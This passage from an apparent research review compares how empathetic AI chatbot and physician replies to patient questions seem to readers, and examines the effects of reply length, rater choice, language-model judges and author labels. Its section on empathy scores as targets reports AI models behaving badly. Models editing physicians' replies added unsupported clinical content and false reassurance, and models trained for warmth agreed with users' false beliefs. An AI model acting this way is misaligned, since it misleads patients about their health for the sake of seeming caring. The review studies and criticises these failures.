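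This is weak evidence that brevity removes the advantage, because with only 20 brief answers, even a sizeable lead could have failed to reach statistical significance. The published accounts also conflict. A conference abstract by Soroudi reports that the brief answers scored clearly higher than the clinicians' (2.88 against 2.01, P < .001), but its figures for the brief answers are identical to those for all the chatbot answers together, which looks like a copying error. Elsewhere in their review, Howcroft and colleagues write that both formats scored above the clinicians.

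Chen, Parsa and colleagues (2024), in *Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Cancer Questions From Social Media*, tried to match lengths on a larger scale. They took 200 cancer questions from r/AskDocs and told three chatbots to keep their answers to 125 words, the average length of the physicians' replies. Six cancer specialists, in two teams of three, scored the answers blind from 1 to 5.

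| Writer | Average words | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 125 | 2.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 136 | 3.17 |
| GPT-4 | 140 | 3.28 |
| Claude | 198 | 3.62 |

Claude scored highest but exceeded the limit by more than 70 words, so its lead of 1.19 points does not come from a fair test of length. The two GPT models nearly kept to the limit and still led by 0.74 and 0.85 points. Claude's further lead over them may come from its 60 extra words or from other differences between the models.

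Even in the GPT comparison, reply lengths were not quite equal, although their averages matched. Judging by the confidence intervals, the standard deviation was at least 80 words for physicians and about 10 for GPT-4. No reply can be shorter than zero words, so with a spread that wide, a few very long replies must have raised the physicians' average. The typical physician's reply was therefore probably well under 125 words, and GPT-4 would usually have written more than the physician who answered the same question.

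The same group's later study gives a rough idea of how much length contributes. In *Patient Perceptions of Empathy in Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses*, Chen, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) had people with cancer rate replies to 100 of these questions. The researchers asked for 100 words, roughly the physicians' average, and again Claude wrote more. Claude 1 averaged 192 words and scored 3.35 for empathy, compared with 2.01 for the physicians. Across Claude 1's answers, each extra word went with 0.0051 more points of empathy, according to the supplement by Chen and colleagues. If that relationship were causal, the 93 extra words would account for

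93 × 0.0051 ≈ 0.47 points

of the 1.34-point gap, or about a third. The same sum for the two versions of Claude 2 in the study gives 7% and 29%.

These are crude estimates, because questions that lead to longer answers may also lead to warmer ones. The article's main text also reports that physicians' longer replies scored higher, but its supplementary table shows almost no linear relation (0.0006 points per word). Still, length probably explains part of the chatbots' lead on forum questions, and a substantial lead remains without it. This fits a second comparison within the study, in which Claude 2 wrote 40 fewer words than Claude 1 and scored 0.37 points higher. Extra words also seem unnecessary for a good score, since GPT-5 wrote the shortest answers in the Japanese intensive care study and tied with experienced doctors.

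### What the chatbot's answers contain

To find out what else raters might be responding to, Ruben and colleagues had eleven trained research assistants code 65 of the question-and-answer pairs from the Reddit study, using the team's own 13-element list for written replies. Five or six assistants scored each answer, and none knew that any of the answers came from a chatbot. The averages in the table are on a scale from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present), and the effect size is the gap divided by the standard deviation of the pair-by-pair differences.

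| Element | Chatbot | Physicians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized, active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Encouraging follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Structured response | 2.04 | 1.29 | 1.38 |
| Biomedical information | 2.07 | 1.51 | 1.28 |
| Non-judgmental language | 2.15 | 1.58 | 0.84 |
| Validating emotion or expressing concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
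| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |
| Directive language | 1.58 | 1.78 | −0.32 |
| Seeming hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |

The largest difference between the two sources is that the physicians seemed rushed. The sources differ less in validation and reassurance, which most people would think of first as empathetic language, than in structure and medical information. Most of these elements also add length. The coders considered how often each one occurred as well as how strongly, so a longer answer had more chances to score, and the table can't separate the effect of wording from that of length.

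Such a list can miss whether an answer addresses what the patient is afraid of. In one example that Ruben and colleagues print, a 28-year-old was terrified after reading that people with an untreated narrowing of the aorta live to 35 on average. ChatGPT acknowledged the anxiety with plenty of validation, described the condition, wrote that the outlook depended on many factors, and suggested a mental health professional. The physician addressed the fear itself, explaining that the figure applied to people who never get treatment and that the patient seemed to have none of the complications that cause early death. The closest item on the list is "personalized, active listening," which also covers other things.

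Single replies also leave little room for asking questions. According to *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, physicians' first replies were often a series of questions, as at the start of a consultation, whereas chatbots listed possible explanations. Ruben and colleagues excluded the 12 of the original 195 replies that asked for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. That was sensible for their design, but exploring the patient's perspective is a standard part of clinical empathy. A doctor who does this in a first message may look unhelpful to someone scoring that message alone.

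Ruben and colleagues then tested whether the coded elements predicted the empathy ratings that ordinary readers gave. They first used principal components analysis, which combines items that rise and fall together, to reduce the elements to four components for the chatbot's answers and three for the physicians'. The components explained 22% of the variance in empathy ratings for the chatbot and 62% for the physicians. The usual correction for variance explained by chance lowers these figures to about 17% and 60%. A "relationship-oriented" component, which included validation, reassurance and active listening, predicted higher ratings for both.

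It is unclear why the list works so much better for physicians. Their replies ranged from curt to expansive, and readers probably noticed that difference at once. ChatGPT's replies almost never seemed hurried, so hurry could explain little of the variation in their empathy ratings, which was about as large as for the physicians' replies. Some of that variation is noise, since only about 11 readers rated each answer. The rest must come from something outside the 13 elements, perhaps how well the answer fitted the question. The list therefore describes how ChatGPT differed from Reddit physicians better than it explains why readers found one ChatGPT answer more empathetic than another. It also can't show that any element changed the score, because nobody added or removed phrases and measured the effect.

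### The halo effect

Some of ChatGPT's lead on empathy may be a halo effect, in which a good general impression lifts every score. In Ruben and colleagues' data, the lead was similar on all five ratings. Among readers who believed a physician had written the reply, it was 1.07 points for empathy, 0.97 for quality, 1.07 for liking, 0.82 for trust and 1.10 for how good the response was overall.

These margins alone can't separate a halo from answers that really were better all round. The 2024 study by Chen and colleagues offers a sharper clue, because its specialists rated readability and there is a standard formula for that too. The Flesch-Kincaid formula estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

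grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

By this formula, the physicians' replies were easier to read than GPT-3.5's (grade 10.1 against 12.3), but the specialists rated them less readable (3.07 against 3.42). The specialists may have been marking down replies they already disliked. The formula also doesn't measure spelling, grammar or layout, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the informal style of forum posts put the specialists off.

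The same specialists scored emotional and cognitive empathy separately, a distinction theorists debate at length, but the two averages were within 0.14 points of each other for every writer. Claude, for example, averaged 3.63 for emotional empathy and 3.49 for cognitive empathy, and the physicians averaged 2.36 and 2.46.

Halo effects have limits. In the Italian multiple sclerosis study, ChatGPT's answer about a possible relapse scored slightly higher for empathy, but most patients preferred the neurologists' answer. Some overlap between ratings is also legitimate. If clinical empathy includes acting helpfully, a more useful answer is more empathetic, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* likewise recommends statements that show how the professional will deal with the problem. Researchers could separate halo effects from this legitimate overlap by having different people rate each quality, or by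 changing a reply's tone while keeping its medical content the same. Until they do, it is safest to treat a single empathy score as partly a measure of how good the reply seemed overall.

### Readers who stand in for patients

Ruben and colleagues asked their online participants to imagine being the patient who had posted the question. Researchers call such people analogue patients and have used them before in studies of consultations. To support the method, Ruben and colleagues cite a 2012 systematic review and meta-analysis by van Vliet and colleagues, *The validity of using analogue patients in practitioner-patient communication research*, and a 2013 test of the method's reliability and validity by Blanch-Hartigan and colleagues, *Can naive viewers put themselves in the patients' shoes?* Blanch-Hartigan and Hall worked on both the 2013 test and the chatbot study, so some of this support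 comes from the chatbot study's own researchers.

More importantly, this support comes from research on practitioners communicating with patients, often with viewers watching a recording. A viewer can see a patient relax or pull back, and can use that reaction to judge what the patient felt. Someone reading a forum post and one reply cannot see how the patient reacted. Evidence that analogue patients can judge a filmed consultation is therefore encouraging for studies of written replies, but it does not validate them.

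The 2025 study by Chen and colleagues allows a more direct check, because physicians had already scored some of the same replies in the 2024 study. At a cancer centre in Toronto, 45 people with a current or former cancer diagnosis each rated replies to ten questions.

| Replies | Patients' rating | Physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|
| Written by physicians | 2.01 | 2.24 |
| Written by Claude 1 | 3.35 | 3.51 |
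| Gap | 1.34 | 1.27 |

The patients rated both sources about 0.2 points lower than the physicians did, but the gap between the sources was almost the same. The two groups' scores for individual replies correlated only moderately. Physicians' ratings therefore seem reasonable for predicting which source patients will find more empathetic on average, but less reliable for predicting how patients will take a particular message.

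The sample is a reason for caution. About seven in ten of the patients were over 65, three quarters were men, and nearly nine in ten were white. The researchers had planned for 200 participants but stopped at 45 after an interim analysis showed a large difference. Stopping early on a striking result tends to exaggerate it. Although the patients had experience of cancer, they were still proxies, because strangers on Reddit had asked the questions.

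The journal later published a correction to the article. The original text gives a standardized difference of 3.46 for a gap of 0.39 points between two versions of Claude, but 2.11 for the gap of 2.10 points between the best version and the physicians. The averages and confidence intervals suggest that these effect sizes are mislabeled. Dividing each chatbot's lead over the physicians by the standard deviation gives about 3.5, 3.1 and 2.1, close to the printed values (3.46, 3.01 and 2.11), so all three probably describe leads over the physicians. Averaging over raters also inflated the effect sizes, as it did in the Reddit study.

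The choice of rater mattered more in other studies. Howcroft and colleagues summarize a study by Xu and colleagues that compared GPT-4's answers to questions about lupus with rheumatologists' answers, in Chinese and English. Both rheumatologists and patients rated the answers from 0 to 10.

| Language | Raters | GPT-4's lead | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Rheumatologists | 0.48 | < .001 |
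| Chinese | Patients with lupus | 0.18 | .249 |
| English | Rheumatologists | 0.13 | .80 |
| English | Patients with lupus | 1.32 | < .001 |

In Chinese only the doctors saw a significant advantage for GPT-4, and in English only the patients did. The contrast may be smaller than the P values suggest. Doctors rating in English gave GPT-4 a lead of 0.13 points with a P value of .80, which implies a standard error of about 0.5, so their results are compatible with a true lead of up to about 1.1 points. The study is good evidence that results from one combination of language and rater can't be assumed to hold for all the others, but poor evidence about which group is more easily impressed.

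Patients do not always favour the chatbot either. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel judged replies to messages from people with cancer, and its judgments differed by task. For messages about patient education, the physicians and the chatbot had the same median empathy score, 4.00, but the middle half of the physicians' scores ran from 3 to 5 and the chatbot's from 3 to 4. For messages about medical decisions, the panel considered 45% of the physicians' replies mostly or fully complete, compared with 15% of the chatbot's.

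Patients who rate their own care also score it differently from other raters. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* covered 41 consultations about advanced breast cancer. Patients gave their clinicians an average of 85 out of 100 for empathy, while the clinicians gave themselves 62, and the two sets of ratings were not significantly related. The English general practice patients in Burt and colleagues' study were also more generous than expert observers, and patients' and clinicians' ratings differed in the AMIE clinic trial as well. In Toronto, by contrast, patients were harsher than physicians, possibly because they had no relationship with the writers they were rating.

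Patients' own ratings also have a practical meaning that proxy ratings lack. In the breast cancer study, patients who perceived more empathy were less anxious after the consultation.

### Language models as judges

Human raters are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models do the rating. They give the model a patient's question and one reply to score, or two replies to compare, along with instructions on what to look for. EMRank, for example, has a model choose the more empathetic of two replies, repeats the comparison with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt, and takes the majority verdict.

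Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Collaboration*, noticed that EMRank forces a choice even when two replies are equally empathetic. They added the option of a tie and compared the results with the choices of three men who had had surgery for prostate cancer. Agreement with the men was 0.57 with Qwen3 as the judge model and 0.55 with Llama 3, compared with 0.23 for the original method in earlier work. Some of that improvement may come from the change of data and models, and three men from one clinical group are a narrow sample of patients.

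The judges' verdicts also show why moderate agreement isn't enough. They found the AI's reply more empathetic than the physician's in more than 90% of comparisons, which tells us little about finer differences between replies. When both replies involved AI, the judges sometimes made opposite choices. The researchers compared answers the model Mistral had written alone with physicians' answers it had edited. Qwen3 favoured the edited answers by 54% to 7%, with the rest tied or unclassified, while Llama 3 favoured the answers written alone by 75% to 25%. A study that used only one of these judges would have reached a firm conclusion that the other contradicts. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt did not define empathy, which may partly explain the disagreement.

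Language models judge empathy more reliably when the task is more specific. *When large language models are reliable for judging empathic communication* (Kumar and colleagues, 2025) covers 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Experts, crowdworkers and language models scored the conversations on detailed components from four established frameworks. The models came close to the experts' level of agreement and were more reliable than the crowdworkers. But the experts agreed less on vague or subjective components, so the models had less of a shared standard to match there. The single question about "empathy or bedside manner" in many chatbot studies is similarly vague. The conversations were also about everyday troubles, so the result may not carry over to medical messages, where an empathetic reply may depend on knowing which symptom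 is serious.

In *Empathy Applicability Modeling for General Health Queries*, Randhawa, Raza and colleagues (2026) asked whether a patient's question calls for empathy at all, since some questions are purely factual and warmth may be out of place in the answer. Two trained lay annotators and GPT-4o labelled the same 1,296 questions. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The two annotators' kappa was 0.52 on whether a question called for an emotional reaction and 0.40 on whether it called for an expression of understanding. GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was higher, at 0.61 and 0.66, but the researchers calculated this only for questions on which the two annotators had agreed, and those are presumably the easier ones.

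The human figures matter more for the comparison studies. If two trained people often disagree about whether a question calls for empathy, a rater who scores a brief factual reply as "not empathetic" may be penalizing an appropriate answer. None of the rating studies so far allowed for this.

Other automatic methods are further from human judgement. Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, used software that sorts text into five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. It classed 37% of physicians' answers as very negative, against 43% to 45% of the models' answers when the models had not been prompted for empathy. On samples of about 50 answers, that is a difference of three or four answers. Such software may also class a truthful answer about a serious illness as negative, however kindly a doctor puts it. Real patients also evaluated the replies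 and preferred, for both clarity and tone, physicians' answers that a model had rewritten. No model did better than the physicians on medical substance, but the "expert" ratings behind that finding were simulated, so they are not independent evidence of what experts think.

### When the score becomes a target

Developers can easily compute an automatic empathy score and use it to choose prompts or train models. Improving the score then becomes a goal in itself, and a model may get better at whatever raters reward without understanding patients any better.

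A mild version of this already occurs in the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues. The best-rated chatbot was Claude 2 with a sequence of extra instructions. The first was to pick out words that expressed the patient's emotion, and a later one defined emotional and cognitive empathy and asked for a reply high in both. According to the study's supplement, the patients who rated the replies received almost the same definitions. The prompt therefore included much of the rating criteria, which the physicians answering questions on Reddit did not have. Claude 2 scored 4.11 for empathy with the extra instructions and 3.72 without them. The patients may well have felt better understood, but the difference also shows how easily a prompt can raise this type of score.

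Asking AI to make a reply more empathetic can also change its medical content. Howcroft and colleagues recommend that clinicians write the substance of a reply and let AI improve the tone. Luo and colleagues tested that arrangement on 163 messages from men who had had their prostates removed, together with their physicians' replies. They broke each reply into separate medical facts and calculated recall, the share of the physician's facts that survive in the edited reply, and precision, the share of facts in the edited reply that the physician's version supports. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the editor, precision was 0.91 when the prompt asked for an "empathic" reply, 0.80 for "high empathic" and 0.78 for "extreme empathic". Recall stayed about the same, so the stronger prompts mainly added facts that the physician had not written.

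These figures measure how closely the edited replies follow what the physician wrote, not whether they are accurate. An added fact can be correct and harmless, such as a suggestion that a softer bicycle seat might help. Two urologists also read the replies edited by Llama 3.1 and flagged 32 of the 163 for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. The most common problem, in 13 cases, was an unprompted suggestion of follow-up, which could cause needless appointments and worry. In four others, the edit gave false reassurance or caused unnecessary fear.

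Ruben and colleagues drew 13 elements from definitions of empathy, including encouraging follow-up and giving reassurance. ChatGPT's answers contained more of each than the physicians' did. A general score for empathetic wording would be higher for a reply that encourages follow-up, whether or not the patient needs it. Telling a stranger on a public forum to see a doctor is usually sound advice, but it is a mistake in a reply from a surgeon who has the patient's results and sees no need for another visit.

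Training a model to be warm may have wider effects than a prompt does. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five language models to write more warmly and compared each with its original version on tasks that included factual and medical questions. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness. Scores on standard tests of ability barely changed, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

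A frightened patient who hopes that a symptom is harmless is in a similar position to those sad users. Agreeing that it is harmless would feel supportive, and a rater without medical training might score the reply highly for empathy. The experiment gives a reason to measure warmth and accuracy together. It does not prove that warmth must reduce accuracy, because the researchers trained for warmth alone, and a commercial developer can train for accuracy at the same time.

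Luo and colleagues found that some of the loss in accuracy can be avoided when the model edits a physician's reply. They added rules to the editing prompt to keep the model within safe clinical limits. On the 14 messages that did not depend on the patient's records, precision rose from 0.89 to 0.93 and recall from 0.95 to 0.99. The machine judges still rated these edits more empathetic than the physicians' own replies in over 90% of comparisons. But for two of the four editing models, both judges rated the edits made without the rules as more empathetic, so a developer choosing between the prompts by empathy score alone would have left the safety rules out.

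## Experiments on what readers are told about the author

Most of the ratings so far came from people who did not know who had written the reply. Patients who type a question into ChatGPT do know, and a hospital that sends AI-drafted messages has to decide whether to tell patients. A reader's opinion of a reply may depend on its wording, its supposed author, or both. Comparing accurately labelled replies can't separate these effects, because the wording and the label change together.

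Researchers use a two-by-two design to separate the effect of a reply's text from the effect of its author label. They collect replies written by AI and by people. For each kind of reply, they tell some readers that an AI wrote it and others that a person did, so some labels are false. They measure the effect of the text by comparing AI and human replies under the same label, and the effect of the label by comparing the same replies under different labels.

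### Text and label in the Reddit replies

Ruben and colleagues used this design with 65 question-and-answer pairs from the Reddit study. Each of 1,454 online participants read one question and one reply, with a statement that either a chatbot or a physician had written it. Ruben and colleagues report these average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Labelled "physician" | Labelled "chatbot" | Effect of the label |
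|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's text | 3.65 | 3.30 | 0.35 |
| Physician's text | 2.58 | 2.33 | 0.25 |
| Effect of the text | 1.07 | 0.97 | |

Averaging each pair of differences gives

effect of the text = (1.07 + 0.97) / 2 = 1.02

effect of the label = (0.35 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.30

The label mattered slightly more for the chatbot's text, but that difference is well within chance, so it is reasonable to treat the two effects as independent. With both labels true, the chatbot leads by 3.30 − 2.58 = 0.72, which equals the effect of the text minus the effect of the label (1.02 − 0.30). The same subtraction works in any two-by-two experiment of this kind, so the AI stays ahead under true labels only if the effect of the text is larger than the effect of the label.

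The label changed trust by 0.36 points, which is 44% of the text's effect on trust. For the quality of the information, the label's effect was only about 20% of the text's. Readers seem to have judged the information mainly from the text, and to have given more weight to who they thought wrote it when they rated trust.

Exclusions may have biased the 0.30 in either direction. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people and excluded the 1,030 who failed an attention check, misidentified the stated author or did not summarize the patient's question. That left 978 people who had read a "physician" label and only 476 who had read a "chatbot" label. If random assignment had originally split the recruits evenly, the researchers kept about 79% of the first group and 38% of the second. Perhaps many people overlooked or misremembered the chatbot label. The remaining readers might then differ between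 the two labels. The estimated effect of the text is less likely to be biased, because under each label similar numbers of people read chatbot and physician replies.

The four averages also conflict with the overall averages that Ruben and colleagues published, 3.25 for the chatbot and 2.60 for the physicians. An overall average must fall between the averages it combines, but 3.25 is below both chatbot averages (3.65 and 3.30) and 2.60 is above both physician averages (2.58 and 2.33). The chatbot scores higher in both sets of figures, but the size of its lead is uncertain by about a third of a point.

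### Identical words under different labels

A simpler experiment varies only the author label on the same text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four written exchanges about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group read that a physician had written the answers, another that an AI had, and a third that a physician and an AI had written them together. Only the third label was true, because a physician had edited and checked drafts from ChatGPT.

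In the first study, 1,050 participants rated answers labelled "physician" 0.27 standard deviations higher for empathy than the same answers labelled "AI", and 0.28 higher for reliability. A second study, with 1,230 people chosen to resemble the UK population, found the same pattern, and participants were also less willing to follow advice they thought involved AI. These effects are small, but differences in wording can't explain them.

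Answers labelled as the joint work of a physician and an AI scored no better for empathy than answers labelled as the AI's alone. The label did not affect how easy people found the advice to understand, so the lower empathy ratings were not a halo effect that lowered every rating. The label also made no clear difference to how many people saved a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers (19.3% for the physician, 18.5% for the AI). People who think less of AI advice may still be curious enough to look at it.

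*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants. An AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. According to Scimex's *AI chatbots can be comforting, but only if we think they're human*, participants found the replies empathetic under either label, but those labelled human made them feel more comforted and understood, and less annoyed or distressed. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that this preference was strongest for replies that expressed shared feeling and care, and weaker for those that mainly expressed understanding. In terms of the old dispute over definitions, people seem readier to accept cognitive empathy from a machine than emotional empathy.

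Suspicion of AI involvement had a similar effect to a label. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, note that the more Rubin and colleagues' participants suspected that AI had edited a "human" reply, the less empathetic they rated it. A doctor's own message could similarly lose some of its value if patients assumed that AI had written it.

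### The AI's lead when the labels are true

Experiments that vary only the author label measure how much an AI label lowers ratings, but they can't show whether the AI's wording makes up for it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) tested this in *AI can help people feel heard* by varying the real and the stated author separately. Participants described a complex situation they were dealing with, received a reply from an AI or an untrained person, and rated how heard it made them feel.

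AI replies made people feel more heard, but an AI label made them feel less heard. In USC (2024), a news release from the researchers' university, Wakslak describes the two effects as similar in size. By that account, correctly labeled AI replies made people feel about as heard as correctly labeled human replies. The label had a smaller effect on people with a more positive view of AI.

In medical messages, the AI kept some of its lead. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System. Members read up to three invented exchanges, about a medication refill, a side effect and a possible cancer on a scan. Either GPT-3.5 or the study's physicians had written each reply, and the label named a human or an AI as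 the author, or there was no label.

Members were more satisfied with AI-written replies than with human-written ones, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and felt more cared for by them, by 0.43 points. An AI label lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with a human label, averaged over both kinds of text. If the effects of authorship and label add up, and Cavalier and colleagues found no sign that they don't, correctly labelled AI replies would still score 0.17 points higher on satisfaction than correctly labelled human ones, though the article's summary could give the opposite impression. The main limitation is that the study, despite its many respondents, compared only three pairs of texts, with one AI reply and one human reply for each topic.

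The third test compared the AI with people trained in support. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) collected written replies from GPT-4 and from volunteers at a Toronto crisis line to ten short personal stories, five happy and five sad. In the main comparison, 247 readers saw the two replies to each story side by side and rated their compassion from 1 to 5. The AI scored 0.83 points higher among readers who did not know who wrote each reply, and 0.38 points higher among those who did. In an earlier experiment, where the human writers were members of the public chosen for their compassionate replies, the AI scored 0.65 and 0.27 points higher, respectively.

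"Expert" may be too strong a word for the human writers in this comparison. The crisis workers were used to talking with callers by telephone, but here they wrote to an imaginary person who could not answer. Readers rated their replies no higher than those of the selected members of the public, so the task may have required little of their training.

The next table compares the experiments. The third column gives the average effect of the text for Ruben and Cavalier and their colleagues, and the lead among readers who were not told who wrote the text for Ovsyannikova and colleagues.

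| Study | Rating | AI's lead from text | Lead with true labels | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues | Empathy | 1.02 | 0.72 | 29% |
| Cavalier and colleagues | Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.17 | 43% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, crisis workers | Compassion | 0.83 | 0.38 | 54% |
| Ovsyannikova and colleagues, selected public | Compassion | 0.65 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Yin and colleagues | Feeling heard | Positive | About 0 | About 100% |

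### Choosing between a human and an AI

In all the experiments above, the researchers decided which reply people would see. Wenger and colleagues instead let participants choose between a human and an AI, and labelled every reply truthfully. In the first three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in a situation such as a father's sudden death, picked a "human" or an "AI" deck of cards, and rated the reply they received. In the fourth, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each one. The researchers then obtained real replies to up to two of each person's situations, from ChatGPT or from a stranger recruited online.

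Participants chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard by them. On a seven-point agreement scale, the AI's replies scored higher on empathy by 0.83 points in the second study, 0.18 in the third and 0.26 in the fourth. Participants also thought the AI's replies had taken more effort. They did not consistently find the AI's replies more authentic than well-written human ones, or feel more connected to the author.

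The preference for humans was modest. In the fourth study, about a quarter of participants chose the AI for most of their situations, and another quarter split their choices evenly. Some people may have alternated between the decks out of curiosity, which would make the preference look weaker than it is. Participants in these studies also gave up nothing by choosing a human. Rubin and colleagues' participants were willing to wait for a human reply even when an AI's was available immediately, and some, according to Workplace Insight, would have waited days or weeks. Willingness to wait is a stronger sign of preference, although someone with chest pain or a frightening test result might decide differently.

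Choosing a doctor who uses AI is a different decision, because the patient still sees a person. Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, showed 1,030 Americans advertisements for fictitious family doctors. Half saw advertisements for doctors who used AI tools for diagnosis and treatment, and the others saw advertisements for doctors who never used them. Participants rated the doctors who used AI as less competent and less warm, on a warmth scale that included empathy and trustworthiness. They were also less willing to book an appointment with these doctors or follow their treatment plans.

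Converting the published test statistics gives gaps of roughly 0.39 standard deviations for warmth, 0.47 for competence and 0.56 for willingness to book. Disclosure would probably lower ratings less in practice than in this comparison. A doctor who promises never to use AI may attract people who dislike it, whereas most doctors' advertisements don't mention AI. A short advertisement also gives readers little other information for judging the doctor. The experiment concerned AI in diagnosis and treatment, so the result may not apply to a doctor who uses it to draft messages.

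Evidence on doctors who work with AI is mixed. The literature review in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) cites some experiments in which people trusted AI-supported doctors as much as unsupported ones, and others in which disclosing the AI support made doctors seem less competent, empathetic or trustworthy.

### Why the label cancels the lead in some studies

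The quality of the human replies probably explains a good part of the disagreement. If an AI label lowers ratings by a few tenths of a point, it will leave most of a one-point lead but can erase a small one. Ruben and colleagues compared the chatbot with brief replies from Reddit volunteers, so it started with a large lead. Wenger and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The AI led by 0.83 points when undergraduate assistants wrote the human replies, but by only 0.18 when earlier raters had selected the replies or crisis workers had written them. However, the situations changed along with the writers. The quality of the human replies also can't be the whole explanation, since Cavalier and colleagues' AI had a small lead and kept more than half of it.

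The effect of an AI label also depends on what readers are asked. In Ruben and colleagues' experiment, the label lowered ratings of trust more than ratings of information quality, and in Reis, Reis and Kunde's it didn't lower ratings of ease of understanding. The AI's lead survived labelling when Ovsyannikova and colleagues asked people to judge the text ("the response was compassionate"), but disappeared when Yin and colleagues asked them to report their own feelings ("I feel heard"). The difference in questions could explain these results. However, Wenger and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same replies, and in their fourth study the AI led by 0.26 points on both, so the difference doesn't explain much, at least when people have chosen the source.

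Emotional stakes may also influence how much the label matters. In Kleinert and colleagues (2026), *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, the AI created more closeness than humans did only when it was labelled as human. Rubin and colleagues' results on shared feeling also suggest that stakes matter, but direct tests give the idea less support. In Cavalier and colleagues' study, the label's effect did not differ significantly between a message about possible cancer and one about a refill. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study, the label reduced the AI's lead about as much for happy stories as for sad ones. However, readers in both studies were imagining the situation or judging someone else's, so neither test had real stakes.

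Yin and colleagues used people's real situations and found a tie. Wenger and colleagues' fourth study also used real situations and true labels, but the AI led. Yin and colleagues assigned the source at random, while Wenger and colleagues' participants had chosen the AI for the situation in which it replied. People may choose an AI for matters where they expect it to do well, or may judge a source more kindly after choosing it. The studies also used different AI systems, and the second took place more than a year after the first was published. To find out which difference matters, researchers could ask people to choose a source, then disregard that choice for a random half of them.

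Some readers may also miss the label. In the first experiment of *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), readers preferred AI-written relationship advice regardless of the label, but 31% of them failed a recall check. If those readers missed the label and everyone else reacted normally, the label's average effect would shrink by about a third but not disappear, so inattention alone probably can't explain this result.

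PsyPost's *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy* describes an experiment in which 84 graduate students in clinical psychology rated AI therapy text higher for empathy until they learned that a machine had written it. The students were training for the work that the AI was imitating, which may have made them harsher than patients would be.

The comparator has the best support among these explanations, but no experiment has varied it while keeping the task, question and readers the same.

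### What blind scores predict about disclosed care

A blind score estimates how well the text itself works, but readers may still imagine an author. Cavalier and colleagues found that unlabeled replies satisfied people about as much as replies labeled as human, and suspect that readers assume a human author unless told otherwise. If so, a blind test is close to presenting the AI's text as a doctor's. AI text labeled as a doctor's got the highest empathy rating in Ruben and colleagues' experiment (3.65), so blind scores probably show AI at its best.

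They may therefore predict fairly well how patients react to AI-drafted messages when the patients aren't told about the AI. Many patients don't know whether their doctors use it. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in which 16% said their healthcare providers had used AI in their care, 37% thought they never had, and 46% did not know. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), more than 80% of the 1,692 physicians surveyed used AI professionally. The two figures measure different things, because much of the physicians' use was for documentation and research summaries that patients never see.

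An estimate of how a disclosed AI would score has to subtract the label's penalty from the blind score. The AI's pooled lead in Howcroft and colleagues' review was 0.87 standard deviations, and the AI label in Reis, Reis and Kunde's first study lowered ratings by 0.27. If both figures applied in the same setting, the lead would fall to 0.60. But the AI's lead over the Italian neurologists who wrote their answers together was only 0.15, so the same penalty would put the neurologists ahead by 0.12. This forecast is rough because the figures come from different tasks and groups of readers, but it suggests that disclosure could reverse the result where doctors already write well. The AI would probably stay ahead where the human replies are short and hurried.

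The wording of the disclosure might change how much it lowers satisfaction. Cavalier and colleagues asked respondents to rank five disclosure statements. The most common first choice, picked by 33%, named the doctor as the author and mentioned automated tools only as an aid. That would be misleading if the doctor had only approved an AI's draft. The researchers argue that patients have a right to know where their information comes from, even if knowing makes them slightly less satisfied. In their data, 78% of respondents were satisfied with replies labelled as AI-written, compared with 82% for replies labelled as human-written.

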